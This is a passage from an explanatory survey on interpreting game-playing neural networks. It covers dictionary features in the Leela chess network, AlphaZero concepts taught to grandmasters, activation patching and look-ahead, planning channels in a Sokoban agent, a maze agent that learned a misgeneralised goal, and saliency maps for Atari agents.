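High precision is stronger evidence when the property is rare. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature unrelated to colour would have about 50% precision for that property. Few squares allow the enemy queen to give mate, so 67% precision is good evidence that the feature is related to mating threats.

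Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features to *feature splitting*, in which several features divide what a person would consider one concept. The king-colour feature, for example, is active on fewer than one in eleven squares of the right colour. It probably detects something narrower than the rule describes.

Lin and colleagues list rules for only about 20 of the nearly 500,000 features in their models and acknowledge that some of the others are difficult to interpret.

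Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features on a scale of 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were and how complex they seemed. The players also scored individual MLP units from the original network.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP units | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The extracted features were much easier to recognise as patterns than the network's units, though they were no simpler. However, sparse training may itself produce consistent features, because each one is active in only a small share of cases. Extracting features from an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the method, but Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

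### One missed checkmate

In the main case study, White can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

Lin and colleagues changed individual features and then let the rest of the original network run as usual:

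| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three bishop features from carrying information from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice those features' contributions | 0.7% |
| Copy the "enemy rook defends this" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

The rook result is consistent with the feature's name, because the queen cannot safely capture on h7 if the rook defends that square. The first bishop result is small. Subtracting twice the features' contributions has a much larger effect, but it does more than remove them and may produce activations that never occur in real positions.

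Removing the pawn feature has almost the same effect as removing the pawn itself. The match is convincing, but the feature is very simple. It is in the first layer, where the network has only just received the information that a pawn is on g2.

The pawn has no obvious connection with the mate, so Lin and colleagues tried to explain why it matters. They suggest that the network overestimates how much its defence depends on the pawn, which makes it too cautious. When they weakened a later feature for queen exchanges, which seems to reflect whether White's queen is protected, the probability of the mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for enemy rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8% to 32.6%. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small compared with the rise of more than 60 points when they removed the pawn, so the proposed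 explanation accounts for only part of the mistake.

For many positions, Lin and colleagues also listed the 100 features that most affected each of the network's two preferred moves. On average, 7% of the features on either list were on both, compared with 0.17% for random lists. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.6%. The network seems to evaluate different moves largely with different features. Some of this separation probably comes from the network's design, because the policy head scores each move from the activations at the move's starting and destination squares.

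### A game with a known hidden rule

It is hard to check a chess dictionary for completeness because nobody knows everything the network should have learned. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task, the Game of Hidden Rules, in which they knew exactly what the agent had to work out. The agent sees nine objects and places them one at a time in four numbered buckets. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. One of two rules applies throughout an episode:

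| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The objects also differ in colour, size and position, none of which matters. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so an agent can try a move that fits one rule and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it. The agent does this in the episodes that Tan and colleagues show. For instance, it puts a triangle in bucket 2 and, after a rejection, puts one in bucket 3. Its weights did not change during these episodes, so it must have used the feedback in its input.

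The agent is a small transformer trained in two stages. It first imitated successful moves from a scripted program, mainly to learn how to output valid moves, and then learned from reward. After the first stage, it already chose the same bucket as the program 57.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four buckets. An agent that knew both rules but guessed which one applied would be right about half the time. The agent therefore probably learned by imitation which buckets suit each shape, and may mainly have learned from reward how to use the feedback.

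Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations with an additional term in its objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the agent's list of scores for its possible actions, and $G$ is a linear function that predicts these scores from the features. The new term encourages the autoencoder to keep information that affects the agent's choices.

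To score the dictionary, they grouped all the features that were at least 80% precise for each concept. When a concept applied, at least one feature in its group was active 78.5% of the time for the chosen shape and 100% of the time for the chosen bucket. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

A group of features can be much less precise than its members because their false alarms add up. Suppose ten features are all active on the same 8 correct decisions, and each is also active on 2 incorrect decisions of its own. Each feature is 80% precise, but the group is active on 28 decisions and correct on only 8, or 29%. Large dictionaries can also score well by memorising. A feature that is active on a single decision is 100% precise for whatever bucket the agent chose there, so researchers need to select features on one set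 of decisions and score them on another.

These scores cover the agent's chosen shape and bucket, which make up most of its action. They do not measure whether any feature represents the hidden rule. The bucket result is particularly unsurprising because the autoencoder's objective rewards information about the agent's actions.

Two features are more closely related to the rule. One is active when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess. The other is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2 and the move succeeds, as it does under rule 1. Each feature is specific to one shape and one bucket, whereas a feature for "rule 1 applies" would be active for all four shapes. The agent may have such a feature, or it may use the feedback to work out the bucket for each shape separately. Probing for the active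 rule and then intervening on any representation found would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Dictionaries usually describe one position at a time, but a chess plan takes several moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that could explain why AlphaZero chose one plan over another, then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters. They published this work as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), with a journal version titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

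They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rated clearly worse. They recorded the network's activations after each move and looked for a list of weights, $v$, that solved

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \quad\text{for every } t \le T$$

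Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ contains those for the worse line, and $T$ is the number of moves. The weighted sum has to be at least as high after each move of the preferred line as after the same number of moves in the worse line. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy this condition, so a working version also has to require some minimum difference. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps most of them at zero.

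For example, suppose a layer has three activations. Subtracting their values in the other line from those in the preferred line gives 2, 1 and −1 after one move, and 1, −0.5 and 0.5 after two. A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others gives differences of 2 and 1, so it favours the preferred line both times. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also added conditions from worse lines that branched off later in the preferred line.

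This procedure can produce a vector for almost any preference, even one that applies to only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the vectors in two ways.

First, a concept had to be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of these positions to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, they also improved more on random test positions, so the concept's positions may have been more instructive in general.

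Second, a concept had to be new. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations vary, first on positions from its own games and then on positions from human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 18 of every 1,000 after both filters.

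They had used a similar method to choose which layers to search. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and counted the independent directions in each layer's activations for each set. In layer 19, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the inputs had almost the same number, 728 and 730. They took the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

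Another explanation is that AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so its activations might vary more on positions from those games even if it had learned nothing about chess that people don't know. A concept that passes the novelty test is therefore more typical of AlphaZero's games, but it may reflect patterns of self-play rather than something about chess that people haven't discovered.

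### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

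| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The journal version gives the fourth player's change as 6 points, but the difference between the scores is 9.) The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%.

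Across the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. By the usual formula, the standard error for results this mixed would be at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

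Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the specific concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may have started to look for more surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think elite players would be less susceptible to it because they routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group that studied one set of concepts and was tested on another would help answer the question. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair given that it had four players and no control group.

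In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better in that line because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be losing otherwise. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

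Schut and colleagues think the concept involves improving the position of the pieces and exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material. The new part may be knowing when to combine the two, which is hard to put into words.

### Do the features belong to the network?

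An extracted feature could be something the network computes and uses, or just a convenient summary of the activations produced by the extraction method. The best evidence that networks compute and use some of these features comes from experiments on BT4. Copying the rook feature to h7 made the mating move less probable, as the feature's interpretation predicted, and removing the pawn feature had nearly the same effect as removing the pawn itself.

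The three bishop features came from separate models of layers 1, 7 and 8, but their directions are very similar. Their cosine similarities are between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random features averaged 0.17. Three models would be unlikely to find nearly the same direction by chance, so the network probably uses it to represent the squares a bishop controls.

But the bishop features also give reason to doubt that each feature is a separate unit of computation. Lin and colleagues found that removing any one of them had little effect on the move. The network seems to spread one function across several layers, and the method splits it into separate features because each model covers only one layer.

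The sparsity requirement can also combine things that the network represents separately. In the example with activations of 3 and 4, the first unit might represent a trapped king and the second an open line for a rook. If the two often appear together, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by using one feature for both, even if the next layer uses them separately. Someone inspecting that feature might reasonably call it "back-rank mate", although the network has no such unit.

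Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, and both choices affect the results. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several. The BT4 models also leave out part of what the network does. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each step's output, but they are less accurate for attention in the middle layers, and what they miss there could matter for some moves.

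Schut and colleagues' vectors are less clearly units of the network's computation. Their method guarantees that a sum of the network's activations, weighted by the vector, separates preferred lines from worse ones, but the network may never calculate that sum. Teaching a student network with positions selected using the vector doesn't test whether it does, because the student learns from the teacher's move probabilities and never receives the vector.

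Repeating the extraction with different random weights, dictionary sizes and training games would show which features are stable. Features that reappeared would be more likely to come from the network, although a consistent bias in the method could also reproduce them. For now, the best-supported features detect pawns, bishops and rooks, and a probe could also have found them. The evidence is much weaker for concepts that nobody had named in advance.

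## Changing a network's activations to see which features it uses

Changing a network's activations can show whether it uses the information that probes and dictionaries find, which those methods don't show themselves. In the game of fifteen counters, this would distinguish the two networks that play identically. Suppose the opponent has just taken three, leaving 12, and both networks are about to take one. If a researcher replaces the activations that encode the pile with those for a pile of 10, the dividing network takes two instead. The shortcut network still takes one, because its choice depends only on the last move.

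### Swapping and removing activations

Take the chess position in which White's rook can give mate on e8, and make a copy without Black's pawn on h7. In the copy, the same move is only a check, because the king can escape to h7. *Activation patching* uses a pair of positions like this to find where a network keeps the information that tells them apart:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the rook move, which might be 90%.
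2. Run it on the altered copy and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original again, but replace one square's activations in one layer with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the new probability of the rook move, which might be 50%.

Researchers often measure the effect in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This patch lowers the probability from 90% to 50%, which reduces the log-odds from 2.2 to 0.

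At the input, the two positions differ only on h7, so patching h7 there gives exactly the altered copy's output, and patching any other square does nothing. Deeper in the network, activations at other squares also carry information about the missing pawn. If patching e8 in a middle layer makes the mate much less likely, the activations there must carry some of that information, and the later layers must use it.

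*Ablation* removes an activation instead of swapping it, usually by setting it to zero. It needs no altered copy, but it removes everything the activation carried, including information unrelated to the question. Both methods can miss a feature that the network stores in several places, because changing one copy leaves the others working. BT4 seems to store its bishop features this way.

### Future moves in a chess network

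In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a network can look ahead without tree search. They studied an older relative of BT4 that had 15 layers and 109 million weights and had learned to match the search results of an earlier Leela network. They used only its policy head, so any look-ahead had to take place within the layers.

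In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives mate on the third move, counting each player's turn separately, by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered copy of this position differs only on h6, so patching h6 necessarily has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, even though no piece moves there until the third move. In the late layers, the most important square is g6, which the policy head uses to score the knight move.

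Jenner and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Of the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most influential reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 when patched. A reduction of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, but lowers 99% only to 94%, so the average doesn't show how often the network would have changed its move.

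The puzzles were far from typical positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that the main network got wrong and those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for the latter. They also chose alterations that greatly changed the main network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker when the two squares differed.

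### How the information travels

Each attention step in this network has 24 *heads* that work in parallel. For every pair of squares, each head calculates a weight that sets how much information one square collects from the other. With 64 squares, that makes 4,096 weights per head.

When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. This head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination (h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). The weight linking these two destinations was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, removing this weight caused a smaller reduction, so the network must also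 have other ways to use the information.

Another 78 heads mostly connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network uses them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from the rook's destination to any square except the one it came from. This reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

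Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the destination of the first. Using the activations after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The experiments on the attention heads show that the network uses at least some of this information.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The label 112 means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight puzzle, while 123 means that all three land on different squares.

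The head that stood out in the earlier study had its largest effect on 112 puzzles. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head did little. The route that Jenner and colleagues found therefore seems mainly to handle captures on the square where a piece has just landed. It was especially important when the line ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer had more effect in longer lines that didn't end in checkmate.

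Patching the destination of the fifth move had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. In 11223 puzzles, the third and fourth moves land on one square and the fifth on another, which repeats the 112 pattern two moves later. The same head appeared to carry information back from the fifth move in these puzzles, which suggests that the network learned a mechanism that works at more than one depth. For the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, probes did only somewhat better on the trained network than on a random one.

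Cruz also found 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This is good evidence that the network represents the later moves of both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes one first move less likely tends to make the other more likely.

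Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network might learn that a sacrifice near the king often goes with a rook move to a particular square, and mark that square without calculating what happens next. Patching the square would still change the move. The experiment on the piece heads makes pattern matching less likely, because the network seems to depend on information about what the piece could do from its new square.

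### Correct moves that the network drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network's failures with the *logit lens*, which feeds an earlier layer's activations to the policy head to see which move it would choose at that point. They did this by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero while keeping those layers' normalisation.

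In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the solution with a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture) in 68.3% of them. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

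Some layers could have found the correct move by luck, because there are many layers to examine and most of the solutions are checks or captures, which the middle layers tend to favour anyway. But luck doesn't explain why, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first after the final attention step and dropped it only in the last MLP.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third-move square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Removing the single attention weight again reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the destination of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network still represented the winning line, which made the winning move more likely, but other computations increased the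 likelihood of a different move more strongly.

Looking ahead therefore does not by itself decide the network's move. Changing a feature can alter the move probabilities even when other features outweigh it. Researchers cannot reliably predict the network's move from an intervention on one feature unless they know what else affects the choice.

### What outweighs the solution

To find out what had outweighed the correct move, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

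$$\sum_m p(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m)-c(s)\bigr]$$

where $p(m)$ is the layer's probability for move $m$, $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after the move, and $c$ is one of the Stockfish terms. If a layer gave 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, the result would be $7 - 6 = 1$. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

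The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted layer 13's activations in that direction. On 10,000 general puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before the shift, but no longer solved 129 others. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random shifts helped much less.

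Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the network's look-ahead, though they acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements these preferences. The experiment supports a role for such preferences, but it doesn't show that the shift simply removed an override. The shift also let the network solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network play more boldly probably helps with many kinds of puzzles, because sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

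They also checked whether the training objective caused the error by running the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have corrected the network. The positions probably never came up in training. A preference for safety may have worked well in the games the network trained on and carried over to rare positions where it was wrong. With enough search, the full program still finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles, but the last layer's preference makes this take longer.

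### Steering a Sokoban agent

In chess, these experiments mostly made a correct move less likely. Researchers use a stronger test in Sokoban, where they choose a new plan for the agent and see whether it carries the plan out.

Bush and colleagues changed their agent's activations using the probes they had trained to predict its later steps and pushes on each square. The agent has three layers, which it runs three times per turn, and a memory that carries over between turns. Each probe has a separate list of weights for each answer, such as "left" or "never". To change the agent's plan, the researchers added the weights for the answer they wanted to the activations at the matching square.

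The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then changed its activations by adding the trained probes' weights for "never" along the short route and for a direction of movement at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

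| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were surprisingly effective. In the walking levels, their success rates varied so much across the five probes that at least one probe in each layer must have worked in more than half the levels. Disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. But the trained probes did much better, and the best evidence comes from the third layer in the box-pushing levels, where random changes almost never worked.

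Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a similar method on a closely related agent in ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations so that the probe read a different direction for a box made the agent push the box that way in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when success meant that at least one of the three other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. They suggest that the agent does not follow some changes because they would make the level unsolvable. For the agent's own movements, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe for them was fairly accurate.

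The agent also appears to use extra time to improve its plan. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it receives a small penalty for doing so. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six turns first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. Waiting helped it solve more levels, especially those where pushing the first box too soon would have blocked the solution.

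### How the agent builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same kind of agent without using probes to find its plan. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one activation per square. They looked through all 96 channels and found that many stood for movement in one direction. In a "box right" channel, a high activation on a square means a box on that square will later move right.

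The researchers classed 59 channels as part of the plan and 37 as something else, then tested each group by erasing its memory at every turn, so that its activations depended only on recent information. Erasing the plan channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the others lowered it by 10.5%. Because the plan group is larger, they also erased random sets of 37 plan channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The plan channels seem to hold most of the information the agent needs over long periods, though the other channels matter too.

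Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases. Changing the channels that encode the agent's own movements redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% in the earlier study, which used a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan as well as to the plan channels.

The weights between channels show how the plan forms:

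- **Starting.** The first plan activations appear next to boxes, targets and the agent.
- **Extending.** If a box will move right from one square, weights in the network activate the "box right" channel on the next square. Other weights extend the path backwards from a target or allow it to turn.
- **Stopping.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights can spread these back along a path, which removes a route that turned out to be blocked.
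- **Choosing.** When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually wins. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between "down" and "right" left both routes active.

The agent's weights encode part of a model of how boxes move, even though no one gave it such a model. This is strong evidence that the features reflect the structure of the game. The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The same kinds of weights appeared in four other networks that started from different random weights.

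Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, so the account is still partial. It is also unclear whether the agent searches in the usual sense, by comparing the predicted results of several plans. The 2024 study found no such comparison, though with low confidence. Suppression between channels selects one of the competing routes, but the activations don't represent a route's length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The agent tends to pick the shorter route because that route connects to the target first.

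### A maze agent that learned two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the corner instead, much as the CoinRun agents kept running right.

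In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the square where the two routes part, which helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the length of the actual path. The agent was evidently more likely to go for cheese that looked close on the screen, even if walls made the route long.

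About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations that followed the cheese around the maze. Researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decisive square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry other information.

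Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5. Changing just this one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze. They measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At those rates, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

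They also calculated how the activations change when cheese is added to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner also changed the agent's goal, drawing it to the corner, but subtracting that difference didn't keep the agent away.

During training, the corner and the cheese were nearly always in the same direction, so the reward did not strongly favor either goal, and the agent learned both. It has cheese channels that reflect the actual aim of the game, along with an attraction to the corner that comes from the particular mazes it trained on.

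### Activations that never occur in play

The main objection to all these experiments is that patching may put the network in a state it never reaches in play. In the example of the missing pawn, patching only h7 may leave the network with activations on that square that imply the pawn is gone and activations on other squares that imply it is still there. If the output then changes, the network may be malfunctioning, or the patch may have triggered a computation that has no role in ordinary play.

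Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that large changes to their Sokoban agent's activations could make it act at random. When they stopped imposing a bad plan, the agent usually went back to a better one. They suggest it did so partly because they had changed the activations for only one square, leaving contradictory information on the others.

One reply is to compare the change with another that should be just as disruptive. If any strange state caused the same damage, patching other squares in Leela would have done as much harm as patching the destination of the third move, but it did less. The attention experiment is particularly informative. The weights with which a square collects information always add up to 1 in normal operation, so setting even one of them to zero creates a state the network can never reach. Setting the other 4,095 to zero takes the network much further from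 normal, yet did less harm. Random vectors are a weaker control because most random directions may have little effect on a network, however large the change is.

Researchers can also keep the changes closer to the network's normal activations. Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from real mazes, although the combination with the rest of the network was new. Swapping between mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the agent's move 11% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much this mismatch matters. In their 2025 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues erased only a channel's memory and let the network recompute its activation, partly to keep the activation near the values seen in training.

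Changing activations gives the most convincing evidence when it produces a specific behavior that damage to the network would be unlikely to cause. A damaged agent might stop taking the short route, but it would rarely push a box along the whole of the longer route and finish the level. By this standard, the evidence that the Sokoban agent uses its plan is stronger than the evidence that Leela looks ahead, because most of the Leela tests measured only how much less likely the correct move became.

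## Which parts of the screen video-game agents rely on

When an agent plays from the screen, researchers can test what it relies on without editing its activations. They can blur part of the picture, hide an object or change how an object moves, and record what the agent does. If they change the game itself, the game draws the new screen as usual, so the network's input is less artificial than an edited activation. Most of these experiments test which objects affect the agent's moves, such as the ball or the paddles in Pong.

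### Blurring the screen patch by patch

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input to which a network's output is most sensitive. The simplest kind uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret and blurred small patches of the screen instead. For a patch centred on the point $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

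$$I' = I \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, so only that patch becomes blurred. If the ball in Pong is there, it turns into a faint smudge.

The network then processes both frames. Saliency is half the total squared change in the raw scores that it converts into move probabilities:

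$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "up" and 0.5 for "down", and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2 and 0.9. The saliency at the ball is $\tfrac12(0.8^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.4$. If blurring an empty corner changes each score by only 0.1, the saliency there is 0.01. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame. They made a second map from changes in the predicted value.

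The method has two limitations. The formula can give a positive saliency even when the move probabilities don't change, since adding 1 to both scores would give a saliency of 1. Blurring also removes everything in a patch at once, so the map shows where the important information is but not whether the network uses an object's position, shape or brightness.

Greydanus and colleagues made maps for agents that beat human baselines at Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the computer opponent could not return. After watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the map marked the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the opponent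 is predictable. However, they made the map by blurring only the latest frame, and the agent had a memory, so it could have known the ball's path from earlier frames.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. The value map suddenly marked the far left of the wall and kept marking it for the next 70 frames, which Greydanus and colleagues interpreted as a switch to tunnelling. They also examined a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent that kept running into ghosts. Its map marked the corridors but neither the ghosts nor Ms. Pac-Man herself. The reward for being caught was zero, so the agent had no direct penalty to learn from.

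Researchers checked the method on a known case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded a strong player's move for some agents and were random for others. Both groups learned to imitate the strong player and reached at least human level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. The method's maps marked the hint pixels much more strongly for the agents that could use them.

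Thirty-one students then compared one agent of each kind playing Breakout. After watching ordinary videos, 48.4% thought the agent with useful hints had the more robust strategy, and 35.5% chose the other agent. After seeing the maps, 25.8% chose the agent with useful hints and 58.1% chose the other. The maps worked well here, but the test was easy because the hint pixels had their own place on the screen and completely determined the right move.

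### Testing the maps by changing the game

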